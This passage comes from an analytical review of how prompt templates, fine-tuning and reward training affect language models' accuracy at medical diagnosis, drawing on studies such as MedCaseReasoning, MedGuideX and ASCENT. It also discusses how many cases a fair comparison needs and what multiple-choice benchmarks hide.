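The Qwen3 results suggest that training could avoid these losses, since trained reasoning raised scores while requesting specific steps in the prompt usually lowered them. Some researchers conclude that a model should learn how to work through a case during training, from examples or rewards, so that the prompt doesn't have to specify the steps. A template may require a form of reasoning that was rare in the model's training. Training on that form can make the model use it routinely, and the model can still skip steps that a particular case doesn't need.

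A structure that works poorly as a prompt can still work well as training data. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025), a study of chest X-ray labelling, compared several prompts on MedGemma-4B, the small medical model from the entrance-exam study. Free narrative reasoning scored slightly better than a strict 12-step checklist, and a prompt that required a differential for every abnormality produced unreadable output 18% of the time. Yet the checklist was the best format for fine-tuning general-purpose models. Those models lacked MedGemma's medical training, so the two results differ in the type of model as well as in whether the checklist was used for prompting or fine-tuning.

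### Imitation and reward

Fine-tuning on written reasoning works by imitation. Each training item pairs a case x with a target text y, which contains the reasoning and then the diagnosis. The training program computes the probability that the model gives to each token of the target, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ over t of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the target text. After thousands of cases, the model writes similar reasoning for new ones. It learns whatever the texts contain, including the order of their steps, their medical facts and their mistakes.

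Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes several responses to the same case, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the update depends on how far each response's score is from the average for that case. If 6 of 24 responses reach the right diagnosis and each earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. The right responses are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. A case that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, has no effect on the update.

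Rewarding a model for the right diagnosis favours any reasoning that leads to it, even reasoning that no doctor would recognise. Developers who want recognisable steps can reward those instead, usually by having another model rate the text, but the training may then favour reasoning that only looks careful.

The structures that researchers train models on can be more detailed than most prompt templates. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) uses six parts: objective findings, a ranked differential of three to five conditions, support for the leading one, reasons for ruling out the others, a statement of confidence and the final diagnosis. The statement of confidence must also mention missing information. In the hip surgery case, it would have been the place to note that the vignette doesn't mention vomiting.

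### Learning from published case reports

The reasoning in *MedCaseReasoning* comes from doctors. Wu and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, started with 98,994 open-access case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential". OpenAI's o4-mini turned each report into a diagnostic case that stopped before the text revealed the diagnosis, and listed the reasons the doctors had given, with quotations. The researchers removed reports with serious gaps, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no final diagnosis, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the rest against their sources. This left 14,489 cases, including 897 in the test set.

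Four physicians reviewed 100 of the cases. They found no invented details in 98% and judged the reasoning faithful and relevant in 93%. In 8%, the diagnosis either misrepresented the report or couldn't reasonably be inferred from the case, which limits how high any model can score. This share may be lower in the test set, because those cases passed a stricter filter.

Besides accuracy, Wu and colleagues measured reasoning recall. For each case,

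recall = doctor's reasons that appear in the model's reasoning / all the doctor's reasons

and the overall figure is the average across cases. A language model judged whether each reason appeared, and a physician agreed with 84 of 89 of its decisions.

One patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other explanations: a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and substance use or another medical condition. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B covered only the return of Wilson disease and diagnosed "post-liver-transplant psychosis". After fine-tuning, it covered all three explanations and diagnosed schizophrenia.

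But the fine-tuned model also wrote that it had ruled out transplant rejection because tacrolimus levels were low. This is backwards, because low levels of an anti-rejection drug make rejection more likely. The text still scored three out of three on recall, which does not penalise added bad reasons. Recall also favours long texts, which have more chances to mention a given reason. Across models, recall correlated with length at 0.79 and with accuracy at 0.71, though the reported p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only eight models.

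In the table, arrows show the change after fine-tuning on the doctors' reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct on one attempt | Correct on any of ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | not available | 47.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0% | 27.2% | 39.8% |
| m1-7b-23k | 49.5% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% → 52.2% | 24.8% → 30.3% | 38.2% → 50.1% |
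| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% → 48.5% | 16.1% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% → 48.6% | 17.4% → 24.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% |

The last column is the "10-shot" accuracy explained earlier. Wu and colleagues justify it by noting that a differential usually contains five to ten candidates for doctors to follow up. A doctor given ten answers would still have to work out which one was right. The ten attempts are also not independent. If they were, and every case were equally hard, o3's accuracy would rise from 47% to 1 − 0.53¹⁰, or 99.8%. It rises only to 64.5%, which means that o3 fails repeatedly on many of the same cases.

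Fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy by 5.5 to 11.7 points. The abstract reports average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in recall, but these two figures seem to be swapped, because the table gives 41% for accuracy over ten attempts and 29% for recall. The paper also highlights that the fine-tuned MedReason-8B beat DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. It did so over ten attempts, but DeepSeek-R1 was slightly ahead on one.

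The improvement partly carried over to 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, none of which were in the training data. On one attempt, Llama rose from 7.0% to 16.9% and Qwen from 7.0% to 12.9%. MedReason-8B, which had already been trained on synthetic medical reasoning, rose only from 16.9% to 17.9%.

The recall gains are harder to interpret. When any of a model's ten responses was correct, Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning from a correct one. Fine-tuning produced a correct response for more cases, and this alone could raise recall if correct responses tend to cover more of the doctor's reasons. Accuracy can also improve without recall improving. MedReason-8B is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and before any further fine-tuning it was 8.7 points more accurate than Llama on one attempt, but its recall was 4.4 points lower.

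### Ranking texts that follow a template

RGPO, the method with four fixed diagnostic headings, first appeared in September 2025 under another name. Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RPRO*, converted each text's ratings for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy to numbers between 0 and 1 and combined the three:

score = coverage × accuracy × (1 − redundancy)

Because the terms are multiplied together, good coverage can't make up for false statements. In one of the paper's invented examples, a text rated 4.8 for coverage, 5.0 for accuracy and 0.1 for redundancy would score 0.94 if each rating were divided by five. A vaguer text with ratings of 3.0, 3.2 and 0.5 would score 0.35.

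The researchers trained the model on the order of the texts they kept, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(text i preferred to text j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ))

Here sᵢ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to text i, and τ sets how sharply the preference responds to a difference in s. Training raises s for the better text in each pair. Another term gives extra weight to the top ranks, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

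The published prompt for exam questions supplies "the patient case and final diagnosis" and then asks for the four steps, so the model was given the answer before it wrote the summary or the differential. This is a weakness in the training texts, because they show how to justify a diagnosis under four headings, which is a different skill from finding one.

The trained model, a Llama with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 27.9% on MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions. The best of the larger models in the RPRO comparison, MedAlpaca-7B, scored 24.0%. With five options per question, as in the paper's sample, guessing would score 20%. The larger models' scores were suspiciously low. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured 38.8% on MedQA for MedAlpaca-7B and 45.8% for BioMistral-7B, which scored 19.9% in the RPRO comparison. Hsu and colleagues don't list a score for the untrained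 Llama, so readers can't tell from the table how much the training added.

Their ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, don't isolate the template's effect either, because every version used the four-step texts. Accuracy on MedQA fell to 23.3% without the step that revises weak reasoning, to 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning on the best texts, and to 25.8% with training on pairs instead of full rankings. Comparison with a version trained on free-form reasoning of similar length and quality would show whether the headings matter.

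The later paper, on a Gemma model with two billion parameters, includes hospital cases, one of which shows the limits of rewarding form. A patient had chest tightness after a second dose of the Moderna vaccine, and the record notes possible mild pericarditis on the ECG. The trained model correctly diagnosed myocarditis, but its reasoning describes the ECG as normal and lists pericarditis as an alternative without discussing it. The researchers credit the reasoning with considering when the patient was vaccinated, but the printed text never mentions the vaccine. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can let through coherent but false reasoning, because the rating model doesn't check facts against an outside source.

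### Turning guidelines into practice questions

Shen and colleagues took their structure from clinical guidelines, which set out what doctors should do under stated conditions. They treated each recommendation as a function Y = f(X), where X is a set of facts about the patient, such as age and test results, and Y is the recommended action. GPT-5.4 extracted recommendations from 841 guidelines and wrote each one as a decision tree. A converter turned the trees into 2,793 short Python programs. One program covers the criteria for diagnosing diabetes and the need to repeat the test.

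Running a program on an invented patient produces an answer and the path of conditions that led to it. GPT-5.4 wrote out each path as step-by-step reasoning, which gave 4,963 training questions. Another 5,028 questions are counterfactual. Each gives the model the recommended action and the patient's facts, with one fact hidden. The model must infer the hidden fact, change a different one, and work out the new recommendation.

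This method ensures that an answer agrees with the program, but the program can misstate the guideline. One program, on collecting urine from children, can recommend both a clean-catch sample and a catheter, although the guideline calls for a catheter only if a reliable clean catch isn't possible.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on both kinds of question and then applied GRPO to the ordinary ones, with 24 responses per question. A response earned −1 if it broke the required format, 1 if its answer was right and 0 otherwise. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning followed the program's path. The resulting model, MedGuideX-9B, improved on all four tests:

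| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGuideX-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedCaseReasoning | 32.7% | 41.4% |
| MedQA | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI (hospital records, four acute abdominal conditions) | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| ER-Reason (emergency department) | 25.7% | 28.7% |

On the MedCaseReasoning cases, training corrected 133 wrong answers and made 55 right ones wrong, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The improvement on ER-Reason is less impressive, because three worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's score to 28.2%. As in the earlier study by You and colleagues, a few examples helped a lot on this test.

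MedGuideX-9B reached a reasoning recall of 62.8%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5. Shen and colleagues give no recall figure for the untrained Qwen model, so the effect of training on recall is unknown. The comparison with GPT-5 is doubtful because its full reasoning, like o3's, is hidden. Despite its lower recall, GPT-5 diagnosed 55.0% of the cases correctly, compared with 41.4% for MedGuideX-9B.

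Two physicians compared the two models' reasoning on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, and preferred MedGuideX-9B's in 77% of the judgments that weren't ties. But the selection of cases explicitly favoured MedGuideX's reasoning, so the figure is weak evidence about typical cases.

### Medical knowledge or the form of the steps

An obvious objection is that a model trained on case reports and guidelines might diagnose better because it has learned more about diseases, or about how specific an answer should be, even if the written steps contribute nothing. *MedCaseReasoning* can't rule this out, because Wu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the same models before fine-tuning. Testing it would have required another group of models trained on the same cases and diagnoses without the reasoning.

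Shen and colleagues provide better evidence. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the raw text of guidelines, its average accuracy on the four tests fell from 53.3% to 48.5%, so exposure to the content was evidently not enough. The result doesn't show that the facts are worthless, because training a model to continue documents may itself weaken its ability to answer questions.

A closer comparison kept the guidelines, the questions and the amount of training the same, but had GPT-5.4 write the answers and reasoning directly from the guideline instead of running the program. The table shows the gain over the untrained model in percentage points:

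| Training | MedCaseReasoning | MedQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers and reasoning written directly | +6.5 | +5.6 |
| Answers and reasoning from the program | +8.7 | +6.9 |
| Program version, imitation only | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| Program version, reward only | +6.2 | +3.7 |

About three-quarters of the gain on MedCaseReasoning, and four-fifths of the gain on MedQA, therefore didn't depend on running the programs. But both versions included written reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning itself. The last two rows show that, on published cases, rewarding right answers raised accuracy about three times as much as imitating written steps, although combining the two worked best.

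The researchers also trained a version of MedGuideX-9B with the same fine-tuning and answer reward, but added points when a judge model found the reasoning consistent with a relevant guideline. Its average accuracy was lower, at 56.2% compared with 58.9% for MedGuideX-9B. The program often had to find the relevant guideline by matching words, so some of the added points may have reflected the wrong one. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about methods such as RGPO, which train on ratings of the reasoning.

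The strongest answer to the objection comes from a test on guidelines that the researchers had kept out of training. They gave each model the guideline text and the patient's details for 100 cases, with three versions of each. The untrained model chose the right action in 176 of the 300, the model trained on directly written answers in 193, and MedGuideX-9B in 205. Every model was given the rule, so better recall of medical facts can't easily explain the difference. MedGuideX-9B's training seems to have taught it to apply a rule more reliably. However, another language model supplied the correct answers for this test, and diagnosis is harder because a vignette doesn't come with the rule that applies to it.

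The researchers obtained all the Qwen3.5 results with the model's trained reasoning switched off and responses limited to 1,024 tokens. In the earlier Qwen3 results, switching trained reasoning on alone raised every model's score, so some of what MedGuideX learned may duplicate what its base model could already do with that reasoning on.

### What is left for the prompt

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought h before its visible report r and diagnosis a. With a template t in the prompt, the probability of a particular result is

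p(h | x, t) · p(r, a | x, h, t)

The template comes before both the thinking and the report, so it can still influence the thinking. A model told to report evidence against each condition may look for some. But nothing makes the thinking follow the template's headings, and if the model settles on a diagnosis while thinking, the template shapes only the report. A user who wants the template to have no effect on the diagnosis can ask for the labelled steps in a second message, after the model has answered. This removes both the risk that the steps will make the diagnosis less accurate and the chance that they will improve it.

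OpenAI has long advised users not to dictate steps to reasoning models. Its *Reasoning best practices* treats them as a separate family that needs different prompts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI recommended high-level guidance for its early reasoning models and warned against the phrase "think step by step". *Using GPT-5.5* advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters" and warns that instructions left over from older prompts can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, since *Using GPT-6* now lists GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent.

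This advice still allows a template that specifies what the report contains. The GPT-5.5 guide recommends describing what a good answer contains, and its sample customer service prompt lists three fields the answer must include. A clinical equivalent could require the leading diagnosis, any dangerous alternative, the findings against each and the tests still missing, without prescribing the order of reasoning. The guide also warns against automatically treating a lack of evidence as a "no", which is the error made about vomiting in the hip surgery example.

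The guide covers general uses such as coding and customer service and reports no tests on diagnosis. The clinical evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Microsoft's simulated panel made GPT-5 slightly more accurate, but simply asking Qwen3 to reason in steps usually lowered its scores on clinical text. Neither experiment used an ordinary template with a few headings. Chai and Zomorrodi argue that rigid steps can over-constrain a model, but they had switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning.

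Shen and colleagues also tried putting a guideline's structure into the prompt. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote a decision tree for each case from three retrieved recommendations, and a program followed the tree to an answer. Average accuracy dropped by 13 points. Poor retrieval may explain some of this drop, which makes it weaker evidence for training over prompting. The system chose the recommendations by matching words, and a tree built from an irrelevant guideline can lead to a wrong answer however well the model reasons.

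Researchers already prompt the two kinds of model differently, which complicates comparisons between them. *CLExEval* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the role of a senior diagnostician and a worked example, but gave neither to HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model. It required both to write a "Thinking" section before the final response. That may be a sensible way to use each model, but a difference in their scores could come from the models or from the extra instructions.

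Many users also can't train a model themselves. Training MedGuideX-9B took about 49 hours on eight graphics processors, after a much stronger model had written its training texts. A hospital that uses a commercial model through the developer's servers usually can't retrain it this way, but it can rewrite a template in an afternoon and test the new version on its own cases.

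## What the accuracy comparisons compare

The results on accuracy so far seem to contradict one another, but many of them answer different questions. A researcher who reports that structured reasoning raised or lowered accuracy may have compared any of these:

- written reasoning with direct answering
- labelled steps with free ones
- several passes with one
- training with prompting

A template may improve accuracy over direct answering simply because the model writes out its reasoning, whatever the format. Testing the template itself requires comparing its labelled steps with free-form reasoning.

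The table groups the earlier studies by what they compared. The last column shows how accuracy changed when researchers added reasoning, labels, extra passes or training.

| Contrast | Study | Model | Cases | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning or direct answering | Savage and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Open exam questions | Higher, but with worked examples added |
| | Wu, Xie and colleagues | 95 models | Clinical text, little of it diagnosis | Lower in 82 models |
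| | Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B | Multiple-choice exam questions | Lower |
| Labelled or free steps | Savage and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Open exam questions | Mostly lower |
| | Savage and colleagues | GPT-4 | Exam questions, hard journal cases | No clear difference |
| | Sonoda and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Radiology quiz cases | Slightly higher |
| | *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* | MedGemma-4B | Chest X-ray labelling | Slightly lower |
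| Several passes or one | Sonoda and colleagues (summary alone) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Radiology quiz cases | No difference |
| | Nori and colleagues | GPT-5, o3 and weaker models | Interactive journal cases | Higher, but not significantly for o3 |
| Training or prompting | Wu, Wu and colleagues | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Published case reports | Higher after training |
| | Shen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Four diagnostic and exam tests | Higher after training, lower with a decision tree in the prompt |
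| | Wu, Gu and colleagues | Eight Qwen3 models | Clinical text | Higher with trained reasoning, mostly lower with requested steps |

The table leaves out both the early interview experiment with text-davinci-003 and Chai and Zomorrodi's test of MedPrompt, because each changed several of these things at once.

The comparison between labelled and free steps matters most for templates, but it has the least evidence. Only two of the studies that make it concern diagnosis from a written case, and the newest model in either is from 2024. Sonoda and colleagues added a second pass along with their labels, so the small gain can't be attributed to the labels alone.

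### Asking for reasoning

You et al. tested ordinary prompts as a baseline for their system of simulated specialists. They ran seven models on published case reports, emergency department cases and hospital records of four abdominal conditions. The table gives each model's average accuracy (%) across the three sets, with and without a request for chain of thought, and with and without five solved cases in the prompt.

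| Model | Plain prompt | Plain, with steps | Solved cases | Solved cases, with steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 25.8 | 35.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.1 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 37.1 |
| m1-7b-23k | 35.2 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| MedReason-8B | 25.5 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 34.1 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50.7 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

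Without solved cases, asking for steps raised accuracy in three models and lowered it in four, and the average change was almost exactly zero. With solved cases, accuracy rose in three models, fell in three and did not change in GPT-5 mini. Only DeepSeek-R1 improved both with and without them. Most of its 4.8-point gain came from the abdominal conditions, where its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.6%, a difference of about five cases out of 52.

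DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B (run in thinking mode) reason before they answer even with the plain prompt. For these three models, the comparison measures only the effect of asking for a second round of reasoning.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, found a more consistent benefit on a different task. They cut licensing-exam questions into stages, such as the history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. At each stage, the model was given the doctors' conclusions from the earlier stages and had to list suspected conditions. It wrote either the list alone or its reasons followed by the list. The researchers scored the lists by F1, so both wrong conditions and missed ones lowered the score.

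Writing the reasons first raised F1 in 11 of the 13 model versions. GPT-5.2 went from 0.53 to 0.57 and Qwen2.5-32B from 0.43 to 0.58. The two exceptions were the best performers, o3-mini (0.72 to 0.69) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.65 to 0.63), and with 305 test questions both drops could be chance. Writing the reasons first can help reasoning models too, since the two Qwen3 models also reasoned before answering and gained 0.08 and 0.09.

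F1 on this test differs from diagnostic accuracy because the scoring penalises an answer that is too specific for its stage. If the doctors wrote "respiratory disorder" and the model wrote "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", the model got no credit, even if the patient had that disease. Writing reasons first may lead a model to give less specific answers, which would raise F1 without improving the final diagnosis.

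*Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 mouth lesions with biopsy results, using a photograph and a short vignette for each. The model ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% of cases when it answered directly and in 55% when it was prompted to reason step by step silently. Two specialists, judging together, ranked it first in 61%. The right diagnosis was among the model's top three in 70% of cases with direct answering and 82% with silent reasoning.

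The researchers report no significant difference between the prompts, but their statistics can't describe 300 cases. A six-point gap in 300 cases is 18 cases, so the prompts must have differed in correctness on at least 18. The paper counts only six such cases, four in favour of reasoning and two against. That net gain of two cases would be six points in a sample of about 33. With 300 cases, a net gain of 18 would have been significant by the uncorrected McNemar calculation if the prompts differed in correctness on 84 cases or fewer.

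The gain also came entirely from the easy lesions, on which direct answering scored 43%, oddly lower than its 67% on the medium ones. The two prompts scored the same on medium and hard lesions, which fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that step-by-step reasoning helps with complex cases.

### Labelled steps against free ones

Hassanein and colleagues also tried a prompt with fixed steps, in which the model gave a provisional diagnosis, criticised it briefly, and then confirmed or revised it. This prompt scored 49%, the same as direct answering and six points below silent free reasoning. The doubts about the sample apply here too. The order of the steps may also matter, because this template starts with a diagnosis, which most clinical templates try to delay.

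Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026) ran a much broader test in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, comparing several prompts on 15 model versions. One was the intuitive prompt designed by Savage and colleagues, which has the model go straight from a cluster of findings to a disease. On 100 hard questions from the MedQA exam set, accuracy averaged 25.1% with direct answering, 26.8% with free chain of thought and 26.6% with the intuitive prompt. The intuitive prompt was more accurate than free chain of thought in eight of the 15 versions and less accurate in seven, about what chance would produce.

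That is reasonable evidence that this particular instruction makes no difference, but the instruction adds little structure. It doesn't ask for a differential or for evidence against any possibility. The questions were also selected for difficulty, since the benchmark kept only those that fewer than half of the systems in an earlier test had answered correctly. Guessing would score 23%. Many of the models barely used the reasoning they wrote.

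The same experiment shows how much the result can depend on the choice of questions. On MedQA, free chain of thought beat direct answering in 11 of the 15 versions. Merenda and colleagues also used MedARC-QA, a set of questions written so that the familiar answer is wrong. There, free chain of thought did worse than direct answering in nine versions and better in only five. The accuracy of one medical model, Aloe 72B, fell from 55.7% to 30.3%. This is surprising, because slow reasoning is supposed to protect against choosing the familiar answer.

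### Several passes and further training

Some of the benefit of several passes may come from repetition alone. You and colleagues included self-consistency among their baselines, with three reasoning texts per case. It beat a single free chain of thought by an average of 0.7 points across the seven models, and by 2.0 points for GPT-5 mini. The gain is small, but self-consistency requires no clinical structure, so a template that uses several passes should have to beat it.

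Merenda and colleagues tested a prompt in which the model plays several doctors discussing the question. On the hard MedQA questions, the prompt averaged 27.4%, slightly above free chain of thought, but results varied widely. Qwen3-32B with its trained reasoning on scored 43.7% with the discussion and 30.3% with direct answering, while the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 7.7% with the discussion and 32.7% without it.

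*ASCENT* is one of the few experiments with prompting and training in the same model and on the same cases. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on their doctors' stage-by-stage lists and reasons. The table shows F1:

| Model | List only | Reasons, then list | Trained, list only | Trained, reasons then list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

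Training improved accuracy slightly more than asking for reasons did in the smaller model, but less in the larger one. Both models were most accurate with the two combined, which suggests that asking for reasons is still useful after training.

It is less clear what the models learned from the training. Precision rose by 0.11 to 0.17 while recall hardly changed, so the trained models listed fewer wrong conditions but found about as many right ones. Choi and colleagues also trained the same models on long free-form reasoning about the same exam questions, which added at most 0.03. They argue that the output format therefore can't explain the gain. But the free-form texts don't show how specific the doctors' lists are at each stage, and a model that learned only how specific to be would also score better.

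### Wording that adds no reasoning

Prompts differ in context as well as in steps, and a small difference in context can matter as much as the steps do. *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* (2024), which shares some authors with the radiology study by Sonoda and colleagues, is the clearest demonstration. Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues gave two models the text of 150 neuroradiology quiz cases. One version of the prompt added two sentences saying that the cases were quizzes meant to teach specialists about rare diseases, and that common diseases were less likely to come up.

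Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first choice was right in 41.3% of cases without the two sentences and 48.0% with them. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that adding them changed the result in about 14 cases, with 12 becoming right and 2 becoming wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 22.0% to 26.7%, which was not significant. Claude's gain of 6.7 points is larger than the 4.1 points it gained from the twelve-category summary on a different set of quizzes, although the two sentences contain no reasoning steps and no medical facts about the patient.

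Asari and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain the result, arguing that the sentences changed how likely each disease was before the model considered the findings. In one case, Claude switched from lymphoma of the nose and sinuses to the correct and much rarer Rosai–Dorfman disease. In another, both models had listed the correct and fairly ordinary diagnosis, a loss of blood supply to the optic nerve after surgery, but dropped it when told the case was a quiz. A template that opens with "You are an expert in rare diseases" could likewise raise a benchmark score while making the model worse at diagnosing patients on the ward.

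Newer models are still sensitive to wording, although the best ones are less so. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence in the MedQA instructions from "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct". Median accuracy across 16 models fell from 86% to 80%. Four leading models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 90%, but Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 lost more than 35%.

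A fair test of labelled steps has to keep everything else in the prompt the same, including the role, the description of the cases, the number of diagnoses requested and any examples. Few of the studies in the first table did this.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Even a well-matched comparison can fail if it has too few cases. As in McNemar's test, only the cases that exactly one of the two prompts gets right are informative. Let d be the share of such cases and δ the true difference in accuracy. The number of cases needed is

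n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Sonoda and colleagues' data supply realistic values. Their two main arms disagreed in correctness on 41 of 322 cases, or 12.7%, and differed by about 4 points. With d = 0.127 and δ = 0.04,

n = (0.698 + 0.297)² / 0.0016 ≈ 620

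Reliably detecting a 4-point gain would require about 620 cases, nearly twice as many as the study had. With 322 cases, the chance of detecting such a gain was about 50%. A difference had to reach about 3.9 points to be significant, so if the true benefit were 2 points, any significant gain from a study of that size would be an overestimate.

The number rises quickly when the effect is smaller or the prompts' results differ more often. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's test of MedGemma, direct and step-by-step answers differed in correctness on 30% of the questions.

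| True difference | Cases needed if prompts disagree on 12.7% | Cases needed if prompts disagree on 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 2,490 | 5,880 |
| 4 points | 620 | 1,470 |
| 10 points | 97 | 230 |

You et al. used between 50 and 100 cases from each source, enough to detect only large effects. Most of the changes in their baselines were one or two points. They ran every prompt three times, which shows how much of the disagreement is noise. On a single set of cases, accuracy typically varied between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of about three points. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise and so lowers d, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of cases.

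Savage and colleagues found "no significant difference" between the two prompts for GPT-4, but their 518 exam questions were too few to confirm its 2.2-point gain with the differential prompt. By the same calculation, they would have needed about 2,000 questions, even if the two prompts rarely produced different results.

### What finished cases and answer options conceal

A vignette is written after somebody has questioned the patient, chosen the tests and decided which findings to mention. A template heading for summarising the case therefore adds little, and a test on vignettes may undervalue it. In the baselines by You and colleagues, GPT-5 condensed the emergency department notes from an average of 1,830 tokens to 647 before any of the seven models received them. A summary step might have helped more on the original notes, or it might have introduced omissions.

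Finished vignettes also tend to include the decisive test result, which makes the last step the easiest. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), the *JAMA Network Open* study that HealthDay described, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, which Chai and Zomorrodi also used. Each case moved from the differential diagnosis to the choice of tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment, and each model's earlier answers stayed in its context. Across all models, accuracy was about 21 points higher for the final diagnosis than for the differential.

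The headline result was that models often failed more than 80% of the differential questions, although their overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. Both can be true because a question counts as failed unless the model selects every right option and no wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question has ten options and the model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so it fails about 80% of such questions. A final diagnosis question probably has a single right option, which makes it much easier to get fully right.

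Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate can't establish this, because a list that is too long also counts as a failure. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, so current models may do better than these figures indicate. The gap between stages still matters for templates. A study that scores only the final diagnosis of a finished vignette tests models at the stage where they already do best, and would miss any benefit a template had for the differential or the choice of tests.

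*ASCENT* shows the same pattern as information accumulates. When models wrote only the list, o3-mini's F1 rose from 0.66 at the first stage to 0.76 from the third stage on, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.43 to 0.66. The prompts for these scores included the doctors' earlier conclusions. When Choi and colleagues made o3-mini build on its own conclusions instead, its overall F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it recovered from none of 275 wrong answers. They attribute the fall to early errors carrying over into later stages. But the score fell by 0.52 even at the first stage, where the model has no earlier conclusion to build on, so something else about the set-up must have contributed.

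Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that the options serve as a differential diagnosis that always includes the right answer, so a model never has to come up with it. The model can also choose the option that looks most familiar without checking that it fits. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by replacing the right option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of 100 questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68 with a chain-of-thought prompt.

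All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other four, which are not reasoning models, lost 26 to 38 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B ended at 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed.

However, the alteration also changed the task. To answer the original question, the model only has to find the best option, whereas the altered one requires it to judge that every remaining option is wrong, including treatments that might be second best, and to choose an unusual answer over all of them. Doctors might lose some accuracy too, but the study didn't test any. The result does show that a score on multiple-choice questions can depend heavily on seeing the right answer, and that asking for a chain of thought doesn't remove this dependence.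 Every arm used a chain of thought, so we can't tell whether it reduced the drop.

Results from *MediQAl*, a set of French medical questions, support the same conclusion. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was about 4 points lower when the question required several steps of reasoning than when it tested factual knowledge or understanding. On open-ended questions, the gap was 7.5 points. With reasoning models, the gap narrowed to about 2 points on multiple-choice questions but was still 7.3 points on open-ended ones, which require a model to write its own answer, as it does for a patient with no diagnosis.

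## Whether the written steps produce the answer

If a template leaves accuracy unchanged, the model may have followed the steps to the diagnosis it would have given anyway, or it may have ignored them. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, but a doctor who checks the steps needs to know whether the model used them to reach its diagnosis.

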